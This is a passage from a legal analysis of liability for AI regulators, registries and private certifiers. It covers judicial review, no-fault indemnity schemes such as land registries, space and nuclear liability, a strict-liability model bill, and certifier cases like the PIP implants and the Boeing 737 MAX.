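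The duty to investigate a death applies even when some of the evidence is secret. Public Law Project's *The legal basis for the duty to investigate* gives the example of Anthony Grainger, whom police shot dead. An inquest, the usual English inquiry into a sudden death, could not consider some sensitive material, so the Home Secretary had to set up a public inquiry that could. After a death involving an AI model, a government might similarly need a procedure that lets investigators examine the developer's secret test results.

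Poor records can also damage a government's defense at the European Court of Human Rights. The court's *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025) says judges may draw strong inferences if a government fails to disclose crucial documents it holds. This rule comes largely from cases about disappearances and deaths in custody, but a family could try to use it against a regulator that refused to produce its log of incident reports.

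### Is procedure easier for a court to judge?

A judge can check whether officials conducted a study or gave reasons, and need not decide whether a model was safe. Some lawyers therefore think courts can enforce procedural duties more strictly than duties to prevent harm. *Vilnes* is good evidence for this. The judges were unwilling to second-guess Norway's system of inspections, but they could see that officials had worried about the decompression tables and had not told the divers.

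The other cases support the idea less clearly. In *Hatton*, the court deferred to the government almost as much on its studies as on the noise. In the Barents Sea case, it agreed with the campaigners that the process had not been fully comprehensive but still ruled against them. León Roubaud and Quaedvlieg conclude in *Greenpeace Nordic*, a note on the judgment, that the court again left the authorities wide discretion, though it protected the environment in other ways.

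Courts can therefore be strict about whether officials took a required step, but are usually more lenient about how well officials did it. To decide whether a study was adequate, a judge needs some idea of which dangers it should have covered, and with a frontier model, experts may disagree about that too. It is easy to prove that officials skipped a study, but a claim that they should have tested a model for one more kind of cyberattack would soon become an argument about safety.

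A claimant can also prove a procedural mistake and still get no remedy. In judicial review, English courts must generally refuse one if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake. A judge may therefore have to guess what the regulator would have decided after a proper study, which again requires some view of the risks.

### The paperwork objection

Critics say a regulator can meet procedural duties through paperwork alone. It could commission a thin study, invite comments, ignore them and approve the run with a page of standard reasons. American environmental law has this weakness. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects, but in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) the Supreme Court held that the law forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has studied the effects may still make an unwise one. Exemptions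 can weaken procedural duties further. The European Court of Human Rights warned that Norway could undermine its climate assessments by waiving them too often.

In the gold mine case, the Turkish authorities commissioned an impact study and then approved the mine, even though the study described the dangers of cyanide to local people and wildlife. When residents challenged the permit, the Turkish court annulled it, relying on the authorities' own study and other reports.

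If the law requires officials to record what they read and decide, victims who later have to prove that the officials knew of a danger will also find that much easier. But a study that only repeats the developer's assurances would give a court little to use, so the regulator should have some of the work done independently.

### Court orders in the United States

Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but it cannot award damages.

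*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits these orders. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage areas that Congress had told it to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a claimant must identify a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. The groups could not do so because the law required the bureau to protect the land but let it choose how.

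A claimant could not get an order requiring a federal AI regulator to supervise training runs properly. If a statute required the regulator to review every incident report, a judge could order it to review a particular report, but could not tell it what to conclude. If the statute set no deadline, the claimant would also have to show that the regulator had delayed unreasonably, which is difficult when an agency has many urgent tasks.

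The regulator might do nothing even after reading the report. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs in executions because it had not approved them for that use. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, partly because agencies must choose how to use limited staff. Congress can change this by telling an agency when to act. For example, a judge could enforce a law requiring the regulator to suspend any model that failed a particular test, but could not easily review the regulator's decision under a law saying it "may" suspend dangerous models.

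Federal claimants also need standing, the right to bring the case. They must normally show that the agency's conduct has caused them a concrete injury, or is about to, and that a court order would help. The Supreme Court relaxes this test for procedural rights. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it said that someone living next to the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would stop the dam. A developer waiting for an overdue decision would easily have standing, but someone with only a general worry about AI would not.

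The federal Act does not cover state agencies, but state courts can make similar orders. In New York, a judge in an Article 78 proceeding can order an official to perform a duty that involves no discretion. A developer missing from the state's published list could use this proceeding to get added, even if the special duty rule barred damages. The RAISE Act creates no private right of action, but that probably would not prevent an Article 78 case, which relies on a separate law.

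California courts can issue a similar order, called a writ of mandate. SB 813 requires the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 January 2028. An auditor could therefore seek a writ if the state missed that deadline, but not if it missed only the governor's earlier deadline.

### Judicial review in England

Anyone with a "sufficient interest" can ask an English court to review a public body's decision or its failure to decide. Judges have interpreted this test generously. In 1994, for example, a campaign group successfully challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia. A civil society group could probably challenge an AI regulator that approved models without the studies the law required. The group would have to bring its claim promptly, and normally within three months.

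The court can cancel a decision or order the regulator to make one, but it will not usually replace the regulator's judgment with its own. In *Hatton*, the European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that this caution had left residents without an effective remedy in England. Before the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force, judges could not consider whether extra night flights were a justified limit on the residents' rights.

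English judges can now consider that question, but only someone whose own rights are at stake can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act. A campaign group could argue that the regulator had skipped a required consultation, but it would usually need a victim to join the case before arguing that the regulator had violated the right to life.

### When the European Commission does not act

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows claims against EU institutions that fail to act. The claimant must first formally ask the institution to act. If the institution does not state its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to go to court. The court can declare the failure to act unlawful, and the institution must then remedy it.

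The Commission can usually end such a case by replying, even if it says no. The claimant may then be able to challenge the refusal in a separate case.

Member states and other EU institutions can bring these claims without showing any special interest. A private claimant must show that the missing decision would have been addressed to it or concerned it directly and individually. A developer could meet this test if the Commission ignored its argument that its model posed no systemic risks. The hospital in Lyon probably could not, because many other organisations face the same danger.

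An outsider would also have difficulty forcing the Commission to investigate or restrict an AI model, because the Commission can choose whether to do either. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to sue France over its banana import rules. The Court of Justice rejected the claim because the Commission had similar discretion over whether to sue.

The table compares these claims with a complaint to the Strasbourg court.

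| Court | Who can bring a claim | What the court can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | People and organisations with a concrete injury | Order a federal agency to take an overdue action | The law must require that specific action |
| New York and California courts | Usually those with a particular stake, though California sometimes lets any citizen enforce a public duty | Order a state official to perform a clear duty | The court cannot control how officials use their discretion |
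| English courts | Anyone with a sufficient interest, but only victims under the Human Rights Act | Cancel a decision or order a new one | Short deadlines, and no remedy if the outcome would probably have been the same |
| EU courts | Member states, EU institutions, and private claimants whom the missing decision would directly and individually concern | Declare a failure to act unlawful | A reply from the institution usually ends the case |
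| European Court of Human Rights | Victims, and some associations in climate cases | Find a violation and award compensation | The court leaves states a wide choice of measures |

In the Barents Sea case, as in the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the individuals' complaints but agreed to hear associations, including Greenpeace Nordic, which has no members.

### Duties that a court could check

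A legislature could make a registry's duties easier to enforce by specifying what officials must do and when. Turkey did this for court judgments. According to a Council of Europe document on Turkey's response to *Taşkın* and similar cases, Turkish authorities must act within 30 days of receiving a court's decision, and people can claim compensation from an institution that misses this deadline.

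The deadlines have to be realistic. An office that receives 400 incident reports a month would have to handle about 20 every working day. If the law required a full investigation of each one within three days, officials might close difficult cases too quickly. A short deadline for a first decision, with more time for serious reports, would work better.

A law for a registry of training runs could include the following duties. The time limits are examples, and the duties to study and give reasons for approvals would apply only if the regulator also approved runs or models.

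- Enter a complete filing in the registry within five working days, or tell the developer what is missing.
- Correct a mistaken entry within two working days of receiving proof of the mistake.
- Before authorising a run, complete a written study that lists the dangers officials examined, the tests they relied on and who carried them out.
- Consult the public before adopting or changing the general safety standards, and publish a response to the main objections.
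- Give written reasons for every approval, refusal and suspension, and publish a version without trade secrets within 30 days.
- Log each incident report when it arrives. Within three working days, record a decision to act, ask for more information or close the file, with the reason and the name of the official responsible.
- Within 24 hours of confirming a serious threat to identifiable people or organisations, warn them or record why a warning would increase the danger.
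- After a death or another serious incident, appoint an investigator from outside the regulator within 14 days. Publish the findings within a year, leaving out only details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

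## When does a state pay without proof of fault?

States rarely compensate people for a regulator's mistakes unless someone proves fault, but there are exceptions. England's land registry pays for errors in its records even when its staff were careful. If a satellite falls on another country, the state that launched it must pay for the damage. After a nuclear accident, the plant's operator pays without proof of fault, and many governments have agreed to add public money.

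### A missed entry in Hemel Hempstead

The judges of England's Court of Appeal disagreed in *Ministry of Housing and Local Government v Sharp* (1970) about how strict a registrar's duty should be. In 1960 the ministry paid a landowner £1,828 because the planning authority had refused to let him build on his land. Anyone who later developed it would have to repay this money, and the local register of land charges recorded the debt.

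Two years later the landowner got permission to build, and a building company asked for an official search of the register before buying the plot. A clerk noted three other entries but overlooked the ministry's, and prepared a certificate without it. The registrar, W. A. F. Sharp, signed the certificate. The certificate protected the buyers from the charge, so the ministry lost its money.

The local council had to pay because the clerk had been careless. The judges disagreed about whether Sharp, the registrar, was also liable, although he had not made the search himself. Lord Denning thought the law gave the registrar an absolute duty to issue a correct certificate. The other two judges disagreed, though Lord Justice Salmon saw some support for Denning's view in the statute, according to a summary of *Ministry of Housing and Local Government v Sharp*. An absolute duty would have made Sharp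 personally liable for the clerk's mistake, which is a good reason to put such a duty on the office instead of the official.

Parliament changed the rule five years later with a bill on local land charges, which carried out the Law Commission's recommendations on charges that a council fails to register or disclose (Hansard, 1975). Under the resulting Act, the charge still binds the land, and a buyer who loses money because of a defective certificate can claim compensation without proving carelessness. If the same mistake happened now, the ministry would keep its charge and the building company would claim from the council.

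### The wrong Taylor

In January 2009 a court ordered the winding up of Taylor & Son Limited, a small company in Manchester. Companies House, which keeps the UK's company register, recorded the order against Taylor & Sons Limited, an unrelated engineering firm in South Wales. According to the High Court's judgment in *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), the order did not include a company number. Internal policy required staff to reject such orders, but managers had never enforced it, and an official with 33 years' experience looked up the name instead. He processed about 200 documents that day and missed the extra "s".

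The firm's accountant noticed the mistake on the next working day, and Companies House corrected its main record but was slower to correct the data it supplied in bulk. Suppliers who thought the firm was in liquidation refused it credit, its bank would not lend it more, and it went into administration in April. RNZ (2015) reports that the firm had employed 250 people and that its former managing director claimed £8.8 million.

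Companies House accepted that it had broken its duty of care if it owed one. The judge held that it did owe one to the firm, for several reasons:

- The official was changing the record of a single, identifiable company.
- Nobody consults a company before making such an entry, so the firm could not protect itself.
- Staff could easily avoid the mistake, and no policy judgment was involved.
- Companies House could raise its fees or buy insurance to cover claims.
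- Registration is compulsory and benefits the public, so it is fair for the public to bear the cost of its mistakes.

The same reasons would help a developer if an English AI regulator wrongly marked its registration as lapsed. But the duty in *Sebry* is narrow. Companies House owed it only to the company whose record it was changing, and did not have to check information that others supplied. Customers who stopped using an AI model because of a false entry would have a much weaker claim.

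The judge also discussed *Reeman v Department of Transport*, a 1997 case about a boat that officials had carelessly certified as seaworthy. Its later buyers lost because the certificate existed to promote safety at sea, not to help people decide what to buy. A bank that bought an unsuitable model because it had a safety certificate would face the same objection. A patient injured by a certified model could argue that the certificate existed to protect people like her. But the buyers in *Reeman* also lost because officials could not have identified them when issuing the certificate, and the same would usually be true of the patient.

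### A register with a guarantee

In *Sebry*, Companies House was liable only because its staff had been careless. Liability for a guaranteed land register extends beyond carelessness. In 1858 South Australia adopted a system designed by Robert Torrens, under which a buyer gets good title to land by registering it and no longer has to trace its history through old deeds. This makes sales safer, but it also allows a mistake or a forgery to deprive an innocent owner of land. Torrens systems therefore usually include a fund to compensate people who lose out.

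England and Wales have a similar guarantee. Under the *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002), the registrar must indemnify anyone who suffers loss for one of eight reasons. According to the *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002), five involve mistakes, for example in the register or in an official search. The others include the loss of a document kept at the registry and a correction to the register that harms a registered owner. The claimant must prove the loss and its cause, but not that anyone at the registry was careless.

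The guarantee even covers some forgeries. If a lender registers a mortgage in good faith that turns out to be forged, the registry removes it and the lender can claim an indemnity. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the registrar argued that the lender had lost nothing, because the true owner was living in the house and her rights would have defeated the mortgage anyway. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument. The law firm Walker Morris wrote that indemnities had previously been so hard to obtain that the guarantee was "a somewhat empty promise". An obligation to pay without fault may be worth little if officials interpret "loss" narrowly.

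Schedule 8 also limits the indemnity. A claimant gets nothing for a loss that results even partly from his own fraud, or entirely from his own lack of care. If his carelessness was only part of the cause, he gets a reduced payment. The schedule also caps the value of the land. Suppose the registry left a strip of land off someone's title in 2005, when it was worth £20,000, and the owner discovers this when it is worth £60,000. If the registry does not correct the register, the indemnity for the land itself cannot exceed £20,000, though interest may be added.

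After paying the victim, the registrar can recover the money from anyone whose fraud caused or substantially contributed to the loss. The registrar can also bring any claim the victim could have brought, for example against a careless solicitor. The victim gets paid without finding the forger, and the registry bears the risk that the forger has no money.

### What the guarantee costs

In its annual report, HM Land Registry (2026) calls itself a "statutory insurer" because it also pays for losses it did not cause. It charged £1.6 million in claims to its Indemnity Fund in 2025–26, down from £6.0 million the year before. These figures include estimates as well as cash payments. In 2024–25 the registry set aside £4.0 million for one large claim and later reduced that estimate to £2.2 million.

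The cost per application is small because so many people use the register. The registry received more than 4.4 million applications to create or update entries in 2024–25, according to HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025), so even that year's £6.0 million comes to about £1.37 per application. The registry identified only 86 of the applications as fraudulent, and paid less than £400,000 on four claims involving fraud or forgery.

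HM Land Registry's Indemnity Fund is an estimate in its accounts of what it will have to pay, not a separate pot of cash. The estimate stood at £43.3 million at the end of March 2026, when the registry held only £13.1 million in cash. About £33.7 million of the estimate is for mistakes already in the register that nobody has reported. Since April 2026 the registry has been able to keep users' fees to cover its day-to-day spending. The Treasury still funds some other costs, and the registry describes its liability as open-ended.

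### Falling satellites

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to prove the damage and its cause, but not fault. If one satellite hits another in space, the claimant has to prove fault as well. People on the ground have no part in the launch and cannot protect themselves, whereas satellite operators have chosen to take part in a risky activity.

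The convention does not cap compensation. A launching state can avoid some or all of its liability by proving that the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. Launching states are also liable for private launches, so governments usually license them and require insurance. British law also makes licensed companies reimburse the government for claims, generally up to a limit in the licence.

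A separate treaty, the 1975 Registration Convention, requires launching states to keep a register of their space objects. They must also tell the United Nations when and where each object was launched, its basic orbit and its general function. This information helps identify whose satellite caused damage, but liability does not depend on registration, so a state must still pay if a satellite it failed to register falls and injures someone.

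A registry of training runs could similarly help victims trace a harmful model to its developer. But the comparison does not support strict liability for the registrar. A launching state pays because it launched the object or allowed the launch, not because its register contained a mistake. A government that authorised training runs would be more like a launching state than a government that only listed them would be.

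The most famous claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Nobody was hurt, but Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, but it got only about half of its claim, after three years of negotiations. One uncertainty was whether clean-up costs counted as "damage" under the convention.

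Governments, not victims, make claims under the convention, and a state's own nationals cannot benefit from it when that state causes the harm. For example, it would not cover an American injured by debris from an American rocket. If an AI treaty copied this rule, it could help a hospital in Lyon that was attacked with an American model, but not a hospital in Chicago.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear law makes the operator of a plant liable, not the regulator that licensed it. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, victims need only prove that a nuclear incident caused the damage. The operator has very few defenses, such as war. Victims can normally sue only the operator, so they don't have to work out which of the plant's many suppliers was at fault. The operator can recover its payments only from a person who caused the damage deliberately or a company that agreed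 to this in a contract.

In return, the law usually lets governments limit how much the operator pays. Since 2022, the Paris Convention has required this limit to be at least €700 million for an ordinary nuclear plant, and the operator must have insurance or other financial security for this amount. If the security falls short, the state must make up the difference. In countries that have joined a supplementary convention, the state where the plant is located provides public money to raise the total to €1.2 billion, and the member states together provide another €300 million.

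The United States relies more on the industry to pay for nuclear accidents. Each reactor site must have $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any losses above that.

The regulator may be better protected under these schemes than under ordinary law. The 1963 Vienna Convention, a similar treaty that covers many other countries, provides that no person except the operator is liable for nuclear damage, and it defines "person" to include a state. Victims gain a claim that is easier to win, but they may lose the right to sue the government for careless licensing.

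Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost far more than any of the caps described above. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, with help from a state-backed fund. Evacuees also sued the government for not making the company protect the plant against tsunamis. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected their claims by three votes to one, reasoning that the plant would probably have flooded even if the government had ordered better defenses. The state therefore provided a great deal of money without being legally at fault.

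### When does no-fault payment work?

These schemes suggest four conditions under which a state can sensibly promise to pay without proof of fault.

Under a no-fault rule, the event that leads to payment should be easy to identify. A court can compare a register with the document that an official should have copied, and experts can trace debris or radiation to its source, so nobody has to decide what a reasonable official would have done. If the claim is that an official made a bad judgment, the parties will argue about whether there was a mistake at all instead of whether the official was at fault.

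The loss should also be measurable, as it is for land, which has a market value. Cosmos 954 shows that agreeing on a figure is much harder when the main loss is the cost of a precaution.

Someone also has to be able to pay. The land registry spreads many modest losses over millions of transactions. The nuclear schemes must cover rare disasters, so they combine insurance with caps, shared contributions and public money. The Space Liability Convention has no fund, but the payer is a state, which can raise taxes.

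Finally, the state should be able to recover its money from whoever was at fault. Otherwise taxpayers subsidise forgers and careless companies. This condition matters less in nuclear law, because the operator that creates the risk pays first.

The table applies these conditions to the six ways in which an AI registry or certification scheme can fail.

| Failure | Is the event easy to identify? | Can a court measure the loss? | Could a fund bear it? | Could the state recover the money? |
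|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording failure | Yes, by comparing the entry with the filing | Often, if the developer lost a particular contract | Yes, with a cap | Only if someone else caused the mistake |
| Detection failure | Only if the run comes to light and clearly required registration | Sometimes, but the total could be enormous | Not without a cap | Yes, if the developer is solvent and within reach |
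| Assessment failure | Yes for a skipped test, but not for a poor judgment | Sometimes, but the total could be enormous | Not without a cap | Often, especially if the developer falsified results |
| Response failure | Yes for a missed deadline, but not for an inadequate response | Sometimes, but it is hard to show what a response would have prevented | Not without a cap | Often, from the developer or whoever misused the model |
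| Confidentiality failure | Usually, unless the secret might have leaked from the developer | With difficulty, because trade secrets seldom have a market price | Yes, with a cap | Rarely, because hackers are hard to catch |
| Wrongful refusal | Yes for a clerical mistake, but not for a disputed judgment | With difficulty, because the developer must estimate lost profits | Yes, with a cap | Rarely |

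No-fault liability fits recording failures best. Suppose a regulator mistakenly marks a valid registration as lapsed, and the developer loses a contract that would have earned it $8 million. Under a rule like Schedule 8, the developer would only have to show the false entry and the lost profit. If the developer had noticed the mistake but waited three weeks to report it, it would get less.

But an AI registry would have far fewer users than a land registry. If 20 developers shared the cost of that claim, each would pay $400,000, compared with the land registry's £1.37 per application. A legislature would probably want to cap each claim or have taxpayers bear some of the cost. Developers could insure against losses above the cap.

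Clerical refusals could come under the same rule. If an official rejects a complete application because he overlooked a page, the mistake is as obvious as a wrong entry. A refusal because the model seems too dangerous is different, since a court would have to assess the danger to decide whether the refusal was wrong.

Leaks are a harder case. Only the regulator could have protected its copy of the files, which is a good reason for it to pay. But a developer could claim that its stolen training methods were worth billions of dollars, and that claim might be impossible to check. A fixed payment for each type of leaked file would avoid this dispute, though the amount would be a rough guess at the real loss.

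Failures of detection, assessment and response can all contribute to a disaster, and the regulator has much less control over the result. A person injured by an undeclared model would find it unfair that a developer is compensated for a typing error while she has to prove fault. But if the regulator promised to pay for every harm it failed to prevent, it would become the insurer of the whole industry. For these failures, a nuclear-style scheme fits better than a land registry's indemnity. It would compensate people for harm from a frontier model, whether or not the regulator made a mistake, and charge developers first. The trust fund that the seabed judges suggested would fill a similar gap.

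### Strict liability for developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, by Alex Tsalidis, would treat developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which American courts already impose strict liability. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, and could not argue in their defense that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

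The bill would apply to developers that had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, though each state could choose a different figure. The model would also have to be capable of tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and of causing harm on a catastrophic scale. Harm would count as catastrophic if it involved any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, in a single event or over 12 months;
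- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months.

If several developers had contributed to a model, the victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then claim a share from the others. Developers that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by models that other people derived from it. The bill would generally exempt cloud providers, universities, and businesses that only used the model, though other laws would still apply to them.

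The thresholds create a sharp cut-off. If a developer's models caused 99 deaths in a year, the families would have to prove negligence or a defect, or rely on some other existing law. One more death could give all 100 families a claim without proof of fault. Whether a family has a strict liability claim for a death in January could therefore depend on how many other people die later that year.

A developer might also argue that it had violated nothing. The text lets people sue for catastrophic harm "from a violation" of the strict liability section, but that section makes developers pay without forbidding anything. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the section pointless, but a legislature could easily fix the wording.

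The bill also doesn't set out how developers would fund damages. Unlike the nuclear schemes, it has no liability cap, compulsory insurance or compensation fund. A large company might be able to pay for a billion-dollar disaster, but a smaller developer could go bankrupt. Victims might then be unable to collect the damages that the bill would make easier to win.

### What the bill leaves for the regulator

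The model bill has no rules on the regulator's liability. It preserves state agencies' existing authority to regulate AI and leaves other state-law claims intact, so victims could still sue an agency wherever existing law allows it. The bill also does not give a developer that has paid for a disaster any right to recover a share from a regulator that ignored its warnings.

A strict liability claim against the developer would matter most after a detection, assessment or response failure. If a catastrophe occurred, victims could sue the developer without showing what the regulator should have noticed. They would have less reason to sue the regulator, unless they could not collect from the developer.

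Smaller incidents would still raise the question of whether the regulator is liable. If intruders used a model to shut down one hospital and a patient died, the harm might not count as catastrophic under the bill. The hospital could argue that its closure had a debilitating effect on public health in the state. That would be easier to show for a region's only major trauma centre than for one of 20 hospitals in a city. If the argument failed, the hospital would have to rely on ordinary claims against the developer and any claim it had against the regulator.

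The bill would not compensate a developer harmed by the regulator, for example through a false entry or a leak. A legislature could combine strict liability for developers with an indemnity for recording errors, because the two rules would compensate different people for different losses.

Strict liability for developers could also make an accurate registry more important. Victims would need to prove that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations and identify who had contributed to the model. A complete registry could provide much of this evidence, as the register of space objects does for satellites. If an official deleted an entry by mistake, a victim could lose her claim, in addition to the developer losing a sale.

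If legislators added compulsory insurance to the bill, a regulator could check it by refusing to register a run until the developer filed proof of cover. It would be easy to establish whether that proof was on file, so the regulator could reasonably owe a duty of result for this check. If it registered an uninsured developer that later caused a disaster and went bankrupt, the victims' loss would also be measurable, at least up to the amount of the missing insurance.

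## Who is liable when private certifiers do the checking?

A regulator may recognise a private certifier and leave it to check the developer, which pays for the check. A patient injured by a certified model has no contract with any of them, so she has to rely on a statute or the general law of negligence.

Under private certification, the certifier rather than the state answers first for a careless certificate, a wrongful refusal or a leak of files the certifier held. The regulator still keeps the registry and looks for undeclared runs. Whichever of them receives a warning may have to act on it. The state can also fail in a new way, by recognising an incompetent certifier or leaving a bad one in place.

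### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. To save money, it filled many of them with a homemade gel instead of the silicone gel it had declared. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the implants ruptured unusually often, and that the scandal broke after the French medicines agency inspected the company in March 2010. PIP closed that year. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud, according to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018).

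Since PIP was insolvent, many of the women sought compensation from its certifier. EU law required makers of such implants to have their designs and quality controls checked by a notified body, usually a private company approved by a national authority. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records.

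Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). According to the court's press release, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations.

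The court also held that notified bodies check medical devices to protect patients. But according to Brick Court Chambers, national law decides when a careless notified body must compensate patients.

### Different results in Germany and France

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV had any sign of the fraud. In 2020 the same court heard a health insurer's claim for the cost of removing implants. The insurer first relied on TÜV's contract with PIP, since German law sometimes lets a contract protect an outsider. This failed because, as Winau, Kaiser and colleagues explain in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, a manufacturer hires a notified body to get its product onto the market, not to give patients rights against that body. But the court held that a notified body can be liable in tort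 for breaking the certification rules, because those rules protect patients. It sent the case back to a lower court.

The French litigation took longer. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV, and a company in the same group that had carried out checks at PIP, liable to distributors and patients (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed that ruling in 2018. TÜV insisted that the fraud had been "undetectable", AFP reports. In early 2021 an appeal court in Versailles ruled for TÜV, while the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold it liable. The Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable that May, but rejected many of the claims.

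The Cour de cassation (2023) decided the main point against TÜV ten years after the Toulon judgment. It held that a notified body that has indications of a problem must test the devices, check the manufacturer's raw material records or make an unannounced visit. Here, the indications were discrepancies in PIP's gel purchase records.

The Cour de cassation also limited the period for which TÜV was responsible. An appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants certified from April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004. The Cour de cassation annulled part of that decision because these findings contradicted each other. By that reasoning, a woman who received fraudulent implants in 2003 might have no claim against TÜV.

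An AI certifier could face a similar situation if a developer declared a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, but its cloud bills showed that it had paid for enough computing to perform twice as many. The developer may only have used its chips inefficiently. Still, under the reasoning in *Schmitt*, the certifier should check the technical records instead of accepting the declared figure.

### The cargo and the passenger

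In England, a certifier's liability depends heavily on the kind of loss. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a cargo ship's hull cracked on a voyage from South America. A surveyor from a classification society, a private organisation that checks ships' condition, recommended permanent repairs but then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank a few days later. The cargo owners recovered only part of their loss from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

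The House of Lords held, by four votes to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Shipping treaties already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who could insure against it. The judges also feared that societies would become defensive and refuse to survey the ships that most needed attention.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Perrett v Collins* (1998). An inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed on a test flight. The court held that both the inspector and the flying association that issued the certificate owed the passenger a duty of care. The passenger could not inspect the aircraft, and it could not lawfully have flown without their approval.

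A patient injured by an AI model would rely on *Perrett*, especially if the law forbade the model's release without a certificate. A bank that lost money on a certified model would face arguments like those in *Marc Rich*. The patient's case is still weaker in one respect than that of the passenger in *Perrett*, because an aircraft inspector knows that any passenger will be on board, whereas a model may injure people who never used it.

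American law can also hold certifiers liable to people with whom they have no contract. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation because it had endorsed the shoes for its own profit. However, she had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, and a hospital attacked with someone else's certified model could not claim to have relied on the certification.

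### The Boeing 737 MAX

TÜV was a separate company from PIP, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

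A panel of international aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that carried out delegated checks. The panel found signs that some of those employees had come under undue pressure. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

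In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families.

Holding the government liable would be much harder. In *Leone v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court held that private doctors who certify pilots' health for the FAA are not federal employees, so the government is not liable for their negligence. A claim challenging the decision to delegate would meet the same objection as the challenge to spot checks in *Varig*, that officials were choosing how to use limited staff. A federal AI regulator could therefore reduce its liability by delegating more of its work.

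California's idea of placing verification organisations inside laboratories would avoid the worst of this conflict, because the evaluators would not work for the developer. But an evaluator who spends years in one laboratory may still hope for a job there, so the regulator needs enough technical staff to notice if the evaluator stops asking difficult questions.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

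The AI Act uses the system of notified bodies that failed in the PIP case. These bodies mainly check certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. They must carry out periodic audits, but the Act does not expressly require any to be unannounced. EU medical device rules, which lawmakers tightened after PIP, require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

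Article 31 requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount. If an insurer covers €10 million and a certified system causes €200 million in damage, most victims will depend on the certifier's own assets.

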